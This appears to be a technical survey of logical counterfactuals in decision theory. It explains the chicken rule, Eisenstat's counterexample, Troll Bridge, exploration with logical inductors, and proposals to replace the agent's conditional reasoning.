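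When an agent with a provability oracle asks whether PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u", it is in effect asking whether U() = u in every model of PA where A() returns a. The chicken rule ensures that at least one such model exists for each action. The agent's code is the same in every model, so if the agent really takes b, something must make it take a in those models. Generally, it takes a because of the chicken rule, since in such a model PA proves that the agent won't take a. The agent therefore judges each action it doesn't take by models in which PA proves something false.

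This does no harm when the payoffs don't depend on what PA can prove. They do depend on it in the Fallenstein problem that misled modal UDT at the fictitious levels. If we assign numbers to the outcomes, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. Löb's theorem explains, without using levels, why modal UDT gets only 5.

Let S be the statement "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1". PA can reason as follows:

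1. Suppose that PA proves S. Then, from the world program, PA proves that action 1 pays 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. Its search goes from the best payoff to the worst, and would have stopped at the easy proof that action 2 pays 5. So it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves A() ≠ 1.
4. So if PA proves S, S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

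PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. An agent that can also use the axiom that PA is consistent escapes this problem, but one can write a corresponding problem for its stronger system.

Fallenstein found this more worrying than a world in which PA can't determine an action's utility, because there we at least know from the lack of a theorem not to expect a good choice.

### A counterexample to the conjecture

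Eisenstat gives a simpler problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world program U() is:

- if A() = 1, return 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not
- otherwise, return 5

The agent program A() is:

- if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", return 1
- otherwise, return 2

This is modal UDT with the unnecessary parts removed. Action 2 obviously yields 5, so the agent only needs to find out whether action 1 yields more.

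PA can prove that action 1 pays 0:

1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. From the agent's code, its search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and work out what the agent does with it. So PA proves A() = 1.
4. From these two theorems, PA proves U() = 10.
5. The world returns 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves that PA is consistent.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
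7. The agent has taken action 1 and PA is inconsistent, so U() = 0.

PA can carry out every step, including the appeal to Gödel's theorem, so it proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". If PA also proved that action 1 yields 10, the agent would take action 1, and steps 2 to 6 would show that PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, takes action 2 and gets 5. A program that returned 1 without searching for proofs would get 10.

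PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() ≠ 0". If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed, the agent would take action 1, and the world would return 0. PA can't rule this case out. Since one conditional has a fairly short proof and the other has none, Garrabrant's conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and, by the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent.

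The misleading conditional also passes the 2011 length test, which checks for a short proof of A() ≠ 1 or of U() = 0, because PA proves neither. The conditional's proof isn't spurious in the sense used so far, because it doesn't rely on the agent not taking action 1.

Comparing a proof with one that doesn't exist may seem unfair, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only like log n, because it has to mention n but not carry out the search. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by simulating the agent's full search and showing that it takes action 2. But every proof of this is longer than n, since the agent would have acted on a shorter one. For large n, the misleading conditional, that action 1 yields 0, therefore has by far the shorter proof.

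Eisenstat locates the error in step 2, which infers from the action that the search succeeded. The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search determines the action. When people use causal diagrams to predict the results of an action, they cut the links between the action and its causes and follow only the links to its effects. Eisenstat points out that logic has no good equivalent of this cut.

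One defence is that our intuition that action 1 would have paid 10 may be unreliable when taking action 1 is logically impossible. Eisenstat allows that one might reasonably be unsure between 10 and 0. It would still be strange for a correct account of counterfactuals to be certain of 0, the less intuitive of the two. Another defence is that counterfactuals depend on what one knows, and we know that PA is consistent, while someone who reasons only in PA doesn't. That would explain why PA couldn't determine the payoff of action 1, but PA proves that the payoff is 0.

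### A second attempt with proof lengths

Garrabrant's reason for not specifying the proof system suggests a solution. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" follows immediately from the world program, which is why we find the other answer wrong. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* develops a version of the conjecture based on this idea. That version came from a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop.

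The new version adds the supposition to the axioms, even if the result is inconsistent. It then compares the length of the shortest proof of a statement with the length of the shortest proof of its negation, and turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a kind of probability. The number is close to 1 if the statement's proof is much shorter.

Eisenstat's example starts from PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and the assumption that A() = 1. These premises contradict each other, but proving this takes some work. U() = 10 follows almost immediately from the world program, whereas U() = 0 requires a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem. So the new version correctly gives 10 a high value and 0 a low one.

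It also gives a sensible account of how far one can reason from a false supposition. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is very long and most short arguments don't involve it. If the supposition leads quickly to a contradiction, every statement and its negation have short proofs, so no value can be close to 0 or 1. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* notes, however, that the new measure doesn't capture how mathematicians reasoned about sets before Russell's paradox. Their reasoning was mostly coherent, even though their axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

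The proposal is meant for an outside observer and leaves open what an agent would do if it used these values to choose. According to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* keeps the general approach of using proof lengths to define what happens in impossible worlds, which requires generalizing the notion of a probability distribution. But a short proof is at best a clue that a conditional is legitimate.

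### The troll under the bridge

Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, turned Eisenstat's example into a story. Demski credits all the results to Eisenstat and, with less confidence, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can avoid the bridge by wading through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. If we call the second option staying off the bridge, or "stay", the world program is:

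- if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
- if A() = cross and PA is consistent, return 10
- if A() = stay, return 0

These are Eisenstat's payoffs, doubled and then reduced by 10, so the decision problem is the same. The agent is more general, because it looks for theorems about what each action yields and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. It stays by default and crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. This kind of agent takes the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem.

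Let C be the statement "if A() = cross then U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. From the agent's code, PA has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Crossing can't yield two different utilities, so PA proves A() ≠ cross.
4. By explosion, PA proves that crossing yields 10. The agent crosses if there is such a proof, and PA can verify this, so PA also proves A() = cross.
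5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves C, C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent stays.

Demski's text omits step 4, which a commenter worked out. Another commenter found a gap in how the text uses Löb's theorem. Demski supposes that the agent crosses and applies the theorem under that supposition, which isn't valid in general. If PA proves "if X, then a proof of Y would make Y true", it doesn't follow that PA proves "if X then Y". The gap is harmless here because C already begins with "if A() = cross", so one can move the supposition inside C, as in the steps above, and apply Löb's theorem after dropping the supposition.

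Both arguments reason from the action to a successful proof search, from the search to the inconsistency of PA, and from there to the worst payoff. They differ in how they show that PA is inconsistent. Eisenstat's agent takes action 1 only if PA has proved that it yields 10, so PA has proved its own consistency, and its inconsistency follows directly from Gödel's theorem. The agent at the bridge might conceivably cross because of a proof that crossing yields 0, so Demski's argument covers both cases by starting from a proof of C, which contradicts either result.

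Explosion appears in step 4, but only as part of what would follow if the agent crossed. PA never proves A() ≠ cross, because there are models in which the agent crosses. In all of these, PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. One commenter thought this result was to be expected, arguing that supposing something PA can neither prove nor refute should be the same as adding it to PA as an axiom. Adding "the agent crosses" excludes every model in which PA is consistent, so the bridge explodes in all that remain. This correctly describes how the agent reasons, but it also raises Fallenstein's worry again, since the agent learns about crossing only from models in which its logic is inconsistent.

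The agent would cross if its proof system included the axiom that PA is consistent, because it could then prove that crossing yields 10. Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT applies to this problem, because any two agents that take the same action get the same result. But the troll in the story objects to flaws in the agent's own logic, and a troll that checks the stronger system for consistency would stop the stronger agent in the same way.

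### The choice and the reason for it

Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision to stay. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that reasons in PA can't prove that PA is consistent. An agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worthwhile therefore has to stay, even though the bridge is in fact safe. An agent with such a strict standard will miss some opportunities.

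The complaint is about PA's theorem that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed. The agent's action has no influence on whether PA is consistent, yet the agent compares its options as if crossing would make PA inconsistent. Staying would be reasonable if the agent did so because it had no theorem about what crossing yields.

These two points are easy to confuse because an agent that could prove nothing about crossing would also stay. The difference matters once an agent can weigh risks, since it might be justified in crossing if it were uncertain about the bridge, but never if it were certain of an explosion.

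Demski sees a dilemma for anyone who relies on the chicken rule. Agents need the rule, or a substitute, to block ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents that use it are vulnerable to the proof about the bridge. Proof-length tests don't avoid the dilemma, since Demski regards them as generalized chicken rules and notes that Troll Bridge was invented to refute them. One could look for a different account of "if", or accept that the problem is too hard.

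### Does it depend on the default?

A commenter under *Troll Bridge* suspected that the result came from an arbitrary line in the agent's code, which makes the agent stay if its search finds nothing in favour of crossing. If the default were to cross, the agent might cross without having proved anything, and step 2 of the argument would fail. Because the result depends so much on this line, it may be more a fact about the program than about proof-based reasoning.

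Demski answers that if the agent reasons sensibly with only one of the two defaults, a designer needs a way to choose the right one in advance for every problem, and Demski doubts that there is such a way. Demski also adapts the troll to the agent, so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. Both would count as dumb reasons to cross. Demski expects the argument to work as before but has not checked this version in detail.

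The second answer makes the problem unfair by Fallenstein's definition. The original troll responds only to whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. The new troll also responds to which line of the code led to the crossing, so two agents that both cross can get different results. The agent would also no longer be treating the consistency of PA as something it controls, because crossing by default would be enough to set off the explosion. Demski grants this, and objects only that the agent rejects an action using a circular argument that the action would show the agent's reasoning to be defective.

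The first answer is stronger, because the result also holds for an agent that includes the worst outcome in its search. The commenter next suggested an agent that considers all the possible utilities from highest to lowest, including −10, so that the default no longer matters. Demski showed that PA can still prove that crossing yields −10, and the commenter agreed.

### The observer and the chooser

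A commenter argued that the agent's conditionals, including the theorem about the bridge, are correct for an observer who knows the agent's code but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. If such an observer sees the agent start to cross, they should expect an explosion, because the agent would cross only if PA were inconsistent. On this view, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause and ignore what it would reveal about the agent's logic.

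Demski agreed and said the example was meant to show this problem. They differed only over whether to say that the agent "controls" the consistency of PA. The commenter found the word misleading because whether PA is consistent determines what the agent does, not the other way round. Demski uses it to describe how the agent chooses. The agent counts whatever its action implies for or against that action, as one would a real effect.

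Someone else asked whether banning this kind of inference would also exclude good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. An agent might think, "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe." By Löb's theorem, PA proves that this bridge is safe. The reply was that the agent can therefore prove it without mentioning its own action, so it loses nothing by giving up the inference from its action to what it must have proved.

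The questioner then imagined a bridge that is safe exactly when the agent would decide to cross it. The reply was that knowing this equivalence is not enough to justify crossing. If a bridge is unsafe and the agent isn't going to cross it, then "the bridge is safe if and only if I cross" is true because both halves are false, but the agent should still stay off the bridge. The equivalence can hold because the agent's decision makes the bridge safe, or it can merely happen to hold, and the material conditional doesn't distinguish the two cases.

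Separating the observer from the chooser therefore identifies the mistake but doesn't correct it. An agent can't discard every fact that its action implies but doesn't cause. Proof-based agents take one box in Newcomb's problem because they treat the prediction as a consequence of their action, although the action doesn't cause the prediction. The agent needs to keep that connection and drop the one between crossing and the inconsistency of PA, but PA proves both in the same form.

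### Is the agent's reasoning sane after all?

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. As one commenter explained it, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its own logic is consistent, which means that the logic is inconsistent and the bridge will explode. So the agent should not cross.

Demski accepted this as a fair summary and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but doubted that it is sound. Demski argued that one should work out what an action leads to before deciding that only a fool would take it, and gave the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player rejects the winning move, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the moves that follow.

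The commenter answered that such caution can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day should be wary of moves that look especially attractive on a bad day and are especially damaging if played badly. Demski conceded this, and agreed that the reasoning at the bridge makes sense if it is of the same kind. But Demski still rejected a circular version, in which the player calls a move foolish only because they would play badly after making it, and expects to play badly only because the move is foolish.

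Eisenstat's derivation suggests that the proof about the bridge isn't circular in this way, even though the proof starts by supposing that PA proves crossing to be disastrous. The derivation reaches the same kind of conclusion without that supposition, using only the agent's rule of acting on proof and the fact that a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. Neither assumes that the action is a bad idea. An agent that acts only on proof therefore has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if its logic had failed, so the defence is fairly good for such an agent. The defence doesn't answer Eisenstat's complaint that the inference runs backwards from the action to its cause.

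Another commenter went further and defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. The commenter argued that if the agent's code implies that it won't do something, and the agent does it anyway, then PA has proved something false about a finished computation and is inconsistent. Speaking for the agent, the commenter told anyone who dislikes this to "give me a new theory of logic". Demski didn't find the idea absurd in itself, but objected that it seems absurd to be certain of an explosion partly because one is certain of it, and that agents who think this way tend to do badly.

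According to Demski, some supporters of proof-based decision theory take the same view and therefore call the problem unfair. Demski thinks the crux is whether the agent can reasonably treat the consistency of PA as depending on its choice. If it can, Troll Bridge is not an argument against proof-based decision theory.

In the exchange about chess, Demski came close to giving up the purely logical case. An agent that requires proof would never risk crossing unless its reasoning had gone wrong, so it has some grounds to take crossing as a sign of error. An agent that can weigh probabilities lacks those grounds, because it could cross as a calculated risk with its reasoning intact. Demski therefore thought the dispute should depend on how that second agent behaves at the bridge.

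## Troll Bridge for agents that use probabilities

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski also presents Eisenstat's result that an agent which compares expected utilities instead of searching for proofs still refuses to cross the bridge, even if the explosion would do it almost no harm. One might expect this agent to cross because it can weigh risks. It can't rule out that its own logic is faulty, but it can give that a low probability and accept a small risk for a large gain.

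### When crossing has probability zero

This agent has a probability distribution P over statements, including statements about its own action. To evaluate crossing, it averages the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities given that it crosses. These are undefined if P(cross) is 0, so Demski's agent needs a rule for that case:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

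The zero-probability rules are a version of the chicken rule. Demski assumes that P assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes and probability 1 to anything PA proves. If PA proved that the agent would stay, crossing would have probability 0, so the rules would make the agent cross.

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. The payoffs are still 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying. As before, let C be the statement "if A() = cross then U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

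1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because C is provable, it has probability 1. So if P(cross) is above 0, the expected utility of crossing is −10.
3. Staying yields 0, so a comparison of expected utilities would have led the agent to stay. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. So if PA proves C, C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

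The agent is then certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters in this argument. If an explosion had a utility of −0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10, step 3 would still hold, because −0.000001 is less than 0. With those utilities, refusing to cross would be justified only if an agent were about 99.99999% sure that the bridge would explode. Yet this agent would refuse even if it thought its zero-probability rule was extremely unlikely ever to apply.

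This happens because the agent conditions on its action. Its ordinary comparison leads it to stay, so any probability it assigns to crossing comes from cases where the zero-probability rule applies. When it supposes that it crosses, it considers only those cases, and the bridge explodes in all of them, however rare they are.

Demski could excuse the proof-based agent's choice because that agent can't weigh risks, but calls the probabilistic agent's choice an outright mistake. That agent should give some probability to a fault in its reasoning and some to a safe crossing, and compare the stakes. Changing its tie-breaking rule so that it crosses doesn't help, because the same argument works if the troll also punishes crossing after a tie.

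A commenter objected that an uncertain agent doesn't need proof to cross, because a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of success is enough. That is true until the agent finds the proof of C, which overrides the rule of thumb. The argument requires only that the agent respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. Demski granted that a limited search needs further assumptions, because it might never find the proof. Another commenter proposed that the agent tell itself that it is generally reasonable, cross, and stop thinking about it. This works for an agent that can control what it thinks about, but only as long as the agent doesn't learn the theorem.

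### The smoking lesion

The agent treats its own crossing as evidence about the world. It rates crossing by the results it should expect on learning that it has crossed, whether or not crossing causes them. Evidential decision theory recommends rating every action this way.

The standard objection to evidential decision theory is the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is therefore evidence of having the lesion, so under the theory, it seems that even someone who would enjoy smoking should not smoke.

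At the bridge, faulty logic takes the place of the lesion. It makes the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, but crossing doesn't make the logic faulty. Demski thinks the comparison suggests that proof-based decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory. Like an evidential agent, a proof-based agent adds "I take this action" to what it knows and looks at what follows, so it treats its actions like observations.

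Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that a person who has already noticed the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. This reply is hard to adapt to Troll Bridge, because the agent would have to check its logic for faults before deciding, and a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against other objections of this sort, but found that those defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

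### From the chicken rule to random exploration

If the agent faces the bridge again and again, one could force it to cross occasionally so that it learns the bridge is safe. Demski argues that forced exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, and connects the two through a series of rules:

1. If PA proves that you won't take an action, take it.
2. If an action has probability 0, take it.
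3. If an action has probability below a small threshold ε, take it.
4. With probability ε, take the action at random.

The zero-probability rule is the same as the chicken rule if P gives probability 0 to refuted statements and to nothing else. The threshold extends the rule to unlikely actions. The expected utilities of these actions are defined, but an agent has little experience of actions it almost never takes, so its expectations about them may be baseless.

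Random exploration differs from the threshold rule mainly in where the randomness comes from. With random exploration, it comes from an outside source such as a coin. Under the threshold rule, an agent that is too confident it won't cross will cross, so it can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a good way to explore, because exploration works only if the agent can't predict it.

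These rules also serve similar purposes. The chicken rule ensures that the agent takes each action in some model of its axioms, and exploration ensures that it takes each action in its own experience. Proof-based agents play chicken even without an explicit rule, and *Musings on Exploration* counts this as an implicit exploration step.

The troll can adapt to exploration. An agent that crosses at random doesn't cross because crossing is a good idea, so the troll counts this as a dumb reason. It now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Demski's exploring agent occasionally tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the earlier rules, except that it breaks ties at random. For any round, it can reason as follows:

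1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10 in this round, and I cross.
2. I can also prove that staying yields 0. So unless PA is inconsistent, my expected utilities are −10 and 0, and I wouldn't choose to cross.
3. So either I am exploring or PA is inconsistent. In both cases, the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

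Experience doesn't correct the agent after that. It crosses only when it explores, and every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion.

So exploration doesn't resolve the designer's dilemma over the chicken rule. An agent that reasons logically needs a rule of this kind to protect it from spurious proofs, but the rule gives it a second reason to take an action, and a troll can punish it for acting on that reason. Once the agent can prove that crossing is bad, only the rule could make it cross, which completes the Löbian argument.

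A plain reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards and sometimes explores at random, can also fail at a bridge where the troll punishes exploration. If it starts pessimistic, it crosses only to explore, and each explosion confirms its low estimate. But a learner that starts optimistic enough crosses from the beginning and keeps crossing, because it gets a reward of 10 nearly every time. Demski therefore doesn't count this failure as a real instance of Troll Bridge, in which the agent, whatever it believed at the start, becomes certain that crossing is bad.

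The learner would also inevitably fail if the troll punished any crossing not justified by a record of safe crossings, because no agent could then build up such a record. But a learner that stops crossing because every attempt ends in an explosion is reacting sensibly. Unlike at the original bridge, it could not have done better by just crossing.

### Beliefs about mathematics as market prices

An agent that doesn't know every theorem needs a theory of logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) offers a partial solution called logical induction, which treats beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market.

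In this market, a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A deductive process adds proved theorems over time. Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares, and a trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

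For example, the digits of π far beyond those computed so far are hard to predict. If shares in statements that such a digit is 7 kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could profit steadily by selling them, because only about one in ten pays out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents until somebody computes the digit.

Demski claims that an exploring agent that relies on a logical inductor also eventually refuses to cross. It may cross safely for a long time, receive 10 in nearly every round and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Demski omits the proof of this claim because it is more complicated than the others.

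*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted as abramdemski (2017), gives an earlier sketch. The agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely and 0 if the bridge explodes, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as exploration. Suppose the inductor has proved that crossing yields 0 in some round. If the round is late enough, the inductor's probabilities will reflect that proof closely enough for the agent to prefer staying. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so it does get 0. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that crossing yields 0.

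Demski had not checked this sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on FairBot, doubted it in a comment. He warned that the phrase "sufficiently large" needs care, and suggested considering a market in which one trader has 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that this trader would immediately lose its influence if the inductor gave every statement probability 1 as soon as it was proved, but agreed that somebody should check the argument more thoroughly.

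*Passing Troll Bridge* examines Christiano's suggestion and finds that the answer depends on the inductor. An agent probably stops crossing if its inductor assigns probability 1 to a statement as soon as it finds a proof. The standard algorithm seems to allow the same failure, through an unexpected loophole. It limits bets by how much a trader could lose, but a bet on a statement that already has a proof can't lose. So as soon as the proof appears, even a poor trader can buy an enormous number of shares and outweigh the rich trader whose bets would lead the agent to cross.

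A modified algorithm closes the loophole by also limiting the number of shares each trader can buy or sell. Here, a safe crossing has utility 1, staying has utility 0.5 and an explosion has utility 0. Traders can buy and sell shares that pay a dollar if crossing succeeds, and a rich trader called the "enforcer" buys them whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected utility of crossing above 0.5, so the agent crosses. The other traders could stop this only by outspending the enforcer. But to push the price down, they have to sell shares for about 50 cents, and those shares usually turn out to be worth a dollar, so they lose money on average.

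The argument assumes without proof that traders who play a losing game will almost never overtake a much richer opponent, though known results about gamblers make this plausible. The argument also requires the market to learn about successful crossings at least as readily as about explosions. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on statements that already have proofs, but the useful theorems about logical inductors still hold for it. *Passing Troll Bridge* presents the method as a hack and suggests that a real solution would not use exploration.

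So Demski's prediction is plausible for inductors whose beliefs reflect proofs immediately, but an agent may avoid it if its beliefs reflect proofs after a short delay. Demski later objected that this escape is unprincipled, because the delay is a small flaw in the agent's beliefs and removing it would make the agent choose worse.

### Actions that leave no evidence

Even without a troll, there are two major obstacles to a decision theory based on logical induction. One is that an agent never observes what would have followed from an action it didn't take.

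Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each bill. One trader has most of the market's money, enough to set both estimates. It trades in conditional contracts, which refund the bet if the agent doesn't take the specified bill. The trader bets that taking the five pays 5 and that taking the ten pays 0, so the agent takes the five. The bets about the five are correct, and the market refunds the bets about the ten. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

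This is a spurious counterfactual that doesn't depend on a proof. *Passing Troll Bridge* disputes the example because of the loophole in the standard algorithm. If the market finds a proof that taking the ten pays 10, a small trader can outbid the rich one. But the post suggests that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either bill, so the obstacle probably remains.

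The threshold rule solves this problem because the agent takes the ten in all but at most a fraction ε of the rounds. However, it would also try a disastrous action in up to the same fraction of rounds. One could let the rate of exploration fall over time. In a scheme that *Density Zero Exploration* credits to Garrabrant, the agent explores with a probability of at least some constant times 1/k on the kth member of every efficiently computable set of rounds. The sum of 1/k grows without limit, so exploration never stops in any of these sets, although its overall rate falls to zero. The obvious way to ensure that exploration continues relies on a trader who bets against exploration, but *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* points out that slow feedback can defeat this method. If the results arrive late, the trader's possible debts may grow without limit, and if it keeps to a budget,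 it may never earn enough.

More seriously, exploring an action can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability that its inductor gave to its taking the five. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. An agent that predictably took the five would get about 105. But the inductor can't predict exploration, so the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent explores. Taking the ten therefore always looks better by 5, so the agent learns to take it and gets little more than 10.

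The same effect can occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent might start by cooperating with an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict it and cooperates, so the agent scores higher than it would have by cooperating. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects as well.

### Computations the agent can't set aside

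The other obstacle is that an agent sometimes does better if it chooses as though it didn't know the result of a computation. Suppose the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor considers both equally likely. The agent again takes a five or a ten. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five if the bit were 0.

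The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. This pays about 5 in the first case and 110 in the second, an average of 57.5. But when the bit is 0, the agent gets no reward based on the prediction, so it takes the ten. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. It therefore always takes the ten and gets only about 10.

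This happens in ordinary life too. Someone who sometimes has a secret may want to behave evasively even when they have none, so that their evasiveness reveals nothing. Poker players bluff for similar reasons. The agent would also want to change its own decision theory. Before learning the bit, it would prefer to commit to taking the five if the bit turned out to be 0.

For ordinary uncertainty, UDT solves this by choosing a policy using the agent's original probabilities. A logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating a fixed starting distribution, so it has no comparable starting point. Universal inductors, a related construction, don't provide one either. According to *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors*, an agent that uses them can set aside its knowledge of which logical theory is true, but not its knowledge of what particular computations return.

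Demski's 2017 post proposes policy selection as a partial remedy. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, for example log n of the n available steps. It then uses these early beliefs to choose a policy for how to use its later ones. If the early beliefs don't yet include the bit, the agent can choose the policy that yields 57.5 on average. It can also take one box in "agent simulates predictor", because it commits before it works out the prediction.

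Demski calls this a "dirty hack" because the theory doesn't determine how early to choose. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows what it should have ignored, but if it chooses too early, its beliefs may still be unreliable. The remedy also doesn't help at the troll's bridge. The early stage has to grow longer over time for its beliefs to improve, so if Demski's sketch is right, that stage eventually includes the proof that crossing is disastrous.

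## Proposals to replace the "if" in the agent's reasoning

An agent that chooses its policy early still evaluates each option by asking what follows if it takes that option, so at the troll's bridge it may still conclude that crossing leads to an explosion. Other proposals replace this "if". A good replacement for "if A() = a then U() = u" would assign a value of 10 to taking the ten-dollar bill, even when the agent is going to take the five. It would also connect the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem to the prediction, without connecting its choice at the bridge to the consistency of PA.

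### Putting a fixed choice in the agent's place

The simplest proposal never supposes that the agent returns something it doesn't return. It treats the world as a function U(X) that takes an agent X as input. In the five-and-ten problem, U(X) is:

- if X returns 10, return 10
- if X returns 5, return 5

Let [a] be the program that just returns a. The agent now searches for proofs of "U([5]) = x and U([10]) = y", and takes the five only if it finds a proof where x is greater than y.

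This removes the spurious proof. "U([10]) = 0" is an equation with no false "if" clause, and PA refutes it with a very short computation. The argument from Löb's theorem also fails. It works only if taking the five makes the misleading statement true, but U([10]) is 10 whatever the agent does. The order and length of the search no longer matter, as long as the agent finds the true values or falls back on the ten.

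An agent that makes several choices needs something more flexible than a constant program. One can change a single choice and leave the rest of the agent as it was, except that its references to its own code now refer to the changed code. Suppose the agent first names a prize, 5 or 10, then reaches for one, and gets it only if the two match. To evaluate naming the 10, it considers a changed agent that names the 10 and then reasons as usual about which prize to reach for. Because the changed agent reasons about its own changed code, it concludes that it has named the 10, so it reaches for the 10. Naming the 10 is therefore worth 10, and by the same reasoning naming the 5 is worth 5. If the changed agent still referred to the original code, its second choice would depend on which prize the original agent names, which is what the agent is trying to decide.

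The usual reply is that this is causal decision theory, except that it cuts the action off from its causes in a program instead of a causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the substitution gives the right answer if the prediction and the choice both appear as calls to X, since U([1]) is 1,000,000 and U([2]) is 1,000. But if the prediction comes from a separate program B(), the substitution misses it and the agent takes both boxes, as Nesov warned. Somebody therefore has to label the copies first, which proof search doesn't require.

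Labels don't always help either, because other programs may read the code they are given. FairBot cooperates with the constant program [cooperate] and defects against [defect], so an agent choosing between them compares payoffs of 2 and 1, and cooperates. PrudentBot defects against both, because [cooperate] is CooperateBot. The agent then compares 0 with 1 and defects, although another PrudentBot in its place would have got 2. PrudentBot's behaviour depends on whether an agent reliably makes a choice or has committed to it in advance, which counts against defending the method by denying that the two differ.

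Substitution handles the bridge problem fairly well. U([cross]) is 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and PA can prove neither value. An agent that acts only on proof therefore doesn't cross, because it can't prove that crossing is worth 10, not because it has proved that the bridge would explode. Demski was prepared to accept this reason for not crossing. If the agent is given the extra axiom that PA is consistent, it crosses.

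### Graphs, proofs and impossible suppositions

A more ambitious kind of surgery changes the output of the agent's algorithm everywhere at once. Soares and Fallenstein explain it with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. In an ordinary causal graph, the two players' actions are separate nodes, so setting the first player's action doesn't change the probability p that the second cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better for every p. Soares and Fallenstein's alternative is to add a node for the algorithm that both players run and set its output instead. This changes both actions, so the agent compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

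The opponent doesn't have to be a perfect copy of the agent. In one example, an artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers do what they expect the agent to do, the agent gets 1.8 on average by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

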